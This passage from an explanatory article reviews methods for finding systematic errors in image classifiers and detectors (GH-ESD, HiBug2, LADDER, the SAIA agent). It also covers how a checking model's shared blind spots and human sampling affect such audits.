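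If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match score is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Asking for a number directly worked only half as well, and offering "not sure" as a third answer worked even worse.

Pointing to the region matters because one image can contain several objects. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were correct when the model judged each face separately, compared with six when it judged whole images.

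Matching hypotheses to images depends much more on model quality than writing the hypotheses does. On a set of photos with planted misleading backgrounds, precision ranged only from 0.67 to 0.69 across the language models that wrote the hypotheses, but from 0.51 to 0.71 across the models that matched them to images. The best matcher, GPT-4o, took five minutes per 1,000 images. Zhang et al. chose a smaller model that scored 0.69 and took ten seconds. People needed 1,500 hours to match and outline objects for the test set of about 12,000 images, although they worked to a higher standard.

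When a group is hard to describe in words, a few human judgements about what belongs to it may have to replace the description. In Zhang and colleagues' test on toxic comments, 2% to 10% of the available answers about group membership were enough, for some groups, to get nearly the same accuracy as using all of them.

The number of answers needed to learn to recognise a group depends on how uniform the group is. A simple learner recognised comments about women or Christians after a few hundred answers. It barely improved at recognising comments with the reaction "sad" or "disagree" before 1,000 answers, presumably because such comments have few words in common. A neural network did well on "disagree" with far fewer answers, but it needed careful tuning. Accuracy can also overstate how well a program recognises small groups. If a fifth of the comments belong to a group, a program that always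 answers "no" is right 80% of the time.

The researchers used existing labels in place of a live annotator, and nobody has run the same test on images. The result is encouraging evidence that a few hundred judgements can be enough to extend a group, but developers of image classifiers can't rely on that number for planning.

### Verifying a hypothesis

*LADDER* and *HiBug2* accept a hypothesis if the group's error rate is high enough. Zhang et al. argue that a fixed threshold is hard to choose and that wrong matches can distort the rate. GH-ESD instead tests whether errors become more common as regions fit the hypothesis better:

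1. Drop every region with a matching score of 0.5 or less.
2. Sort the rest by score and slide a window along the list.
3. In each window with at least five regions, fit a straight line to the errors.
4. Accept the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

If the error rate is 10% at a score of 0.6, 20% at 0.7 and 30% at 0.8, the slope is 1 and the hypothesis passes. In the paper's examples, "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and "cars severely hidden by trees" had too few examples to judge.

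The rule can accept a pattern that is only chance, because one steep window is enough to pass and a window can be very small. If five regions have scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the detector gets only the last two wrong, the slope is 30, although those two errors could easily be chance. The rule can also reject a real weakness. If a detector misses 60% of bicycles at every score above 0.5 and 20% of all others, the line is flat despite the 40-point gap.

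Zhang et al. also tried a stricter test that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It had about the same F1 (0.78 against 0.77) and held up when they corrected for the number of hypotheses, so the first weakness seems to have done little harm in their data. The F1 advantage over a simple error-rate threshold was a modest 3.7%.

To score the method, the researchers ran five models on the 12,000 images and collected their errors. Three experts with at least four years' experience studied these errors and defined 21 groups for detection and 21 for segmentation, which means outlining objects exactly. Annotators then marked every object that belonged to a group. These are the results for detection:

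| | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reported | 3,666 | 102 |
| Share of reported groups that match an expert group | 36% | 74% |
| Share of expert groups found | 71% | 90% |
| Share of the ten best matches that belong to the expert group | 63% | 73% |

Sentences can express relations that a list of tags can't, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A developer can also read 102 hypotheses much more easily than 3,666.

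The test is easier than real use, however, because the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers wherever an object belonged to none of the expert groups. This removed all the unexplained errors that could have produced false trends. It also means that reporting a real weakness the experts had overlooked could only count against the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and also decided whether a reported group matched an expert group, so it may have favoured wording like its own. The advantage is smaller in the last row of the table, which relies on the annotators' marks instead.

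Retraining is another check. Zhang et al. trained a detector further, giving more weight to images with a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary training on bicycle photos. But the weighted training also used a learning rate five times as high, which could explain some of the difference.

### Agents that run experiments

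A program can also test a hypothesis by making new images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that does this. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write small programs that find the highest-scoring images, generate new ones or edit existing ones, and then run the model under test.

When the agent reaches a conclusion, it has to predict the model's behaviour. In one run, it concluded that a model relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. It generated images of teddy bears inside and outside such settings and compared the scores. Images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the agent revised its conclusion and tested again. Like the triple 1, 2, 3 in Wason's task, images without the suspected attribute can show that a guess is too narrow or wrong.

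The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models they had built to depend on a known attribute. One bird detector, for example, gave lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than the conclusions of agents without the self-check, and generally improved from round to round. GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true attribute and chose SAIA's in about 60% of cases where the dependence was strong, a fairly small advantage given that 50% would be a tie.

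Some models depended on two attributes. When a model needed both, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A developer who fixed only the dependence on that attribute would still have a faulty model.

SAIA also examined public models and reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms, and that a detector for self-driving cars depends on crosswalks to find pedestrians. It drew these conclusions from generated images, so someone would need to check them on real photographs.

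The main experiments with GH-ESD, *LADDER*, *HiBug2* and SAIA compare programs with other programs, not with people who search the same images. GH-ESD reproduced 90% of three experts' work, but that doesn't show whether it would have found more than they did. In the closest direct comparison, which Lippmann and colleagues ran on text, examples from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors more than people's examples did.

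*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) has a design that could fill this gap. A person or a program compares an image with its altered copy and decides whether to add the copy to the training data. A control that decides at random makes it possible to distinguish the effect of the judgement from the effect of having more images.

### When the checker has the same blind spot

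Suppose a collection contains 100 stop signs in snow, and a detector misses 40 of them. A vision-language model tags the photos but fails to recognise 30 of the signs. If its failures are unrelated to the detector's, the tagged group has 70 signs, of which the detector misses about 28. The error rate is still 40%, and the weakness is easy to see. But if snow covers those 30 signs so thickly that both models fail on them, the detector misses only 10 of the 70 tagged signs. The error rate appears to be 14%, so the program reports no problem.

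Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average. That is true of unrelated mistakes, but the example shows why it need not be true of shared ones. They did not test the claim, and the comparison by Konforti and colleagues does not test it either, because it gave *HiBug2* the true concept labels instead of a model's tags.

Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots. *HiBug2* found that the worst-performing tenth of groups overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors. *LADDER* found similar misleading cues in classifiers with different designs and pretraining, including CLIP's. If CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, searching with it for "teacher" will return few photos of teachers outdoors, which are the photos needed to expose the same reliance on classrooms in another model.

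Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a label is correct either. Kisel and colleagues' annotators found a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble in one ImageNet photo, but GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 all labelled it "scuba diver".

A language model's biases can also narrow the search. SAIA did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, than on models whose dependencies matched stereotypes. The SAIA paper gives the language model's own biases as the likely reason. GH-ESD found none of the right examples for one of its 21 segmentation groups, surfboards that a model had missed because they were on land. GH-ESD's vision-language model may also have associated surfboards with water, though the paper does not establish the cause.

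Other results suggest that the overlap is limited. Three bear classifiers trained on very different data had worst groups that overlapped by only 31%. GPT-4o corrected some labels that ImageNet classifiers had learned to reproduce. A checker trained differently from the classifier is therefore a better choice than a larger version of the same model. Where correct labels exist, as in GH-ESD's tests, a checker's mistake can only put an image in the wrong group, not make a wrong prediction count as correct.

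When a program edits training images to break a classifier's dependence on a misleading cue, an automatic validator accepts an edit, such as a new background, if it judges that the object is unchanged. Sometimes it wrongly accepts an edit that altered the object. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out how much a given rate of wrong decisions matters. People can limit the remaining risk by checking a random sample of the validator's decisions.

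In a simplified mathematical model with one misleading cue left uncorrected, the retrained classifier stays reliable only if the share of bad edits is below

tolerance = (p − r) / (2p − 1)

p is how often the object's real features point to the right class in training, and r is how often the remaining cue does. If p is 0.95, the limit is 17% when r is 0.80 and 6% when r is 0.90. In a simulation with noise-free training data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples made the classifier fail completely on the worst group. Standard techniques against overfitting restored some tolerance of bad edits.

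A modest sample can show whether the validator is good enough. If people check 100 randomly chosen edits and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all edits are bad. If they find three, that limit rises to 7.6%.

But a sample of accepted cases can't reveal what the program wrongly rejected. In the stop-sign example, all 70 tagged photos really do show a sign in snow, so people who checked only those would find no mistakes. Alavi's guarantee has the same gap, since it assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on what the image shows. So people also need to check rejected images. If the collection has 10,000 photos, a random 200 of the rejected ones would contain fewer than one of the missing signs on average. Sampling only from the detector's errors would find more. If it made 500 errors in all, a random 200 of the untagged ones would contain about 12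 missing signs.

The people in such a check also have to do the work themselves. Oppenlaender and colleagues report growing concern that crowd workers use language models to complete their tasks. A worker who gives each photo to a vision-language model and copies its answer reintroduces the blind spot that the sample was meant to reveal.
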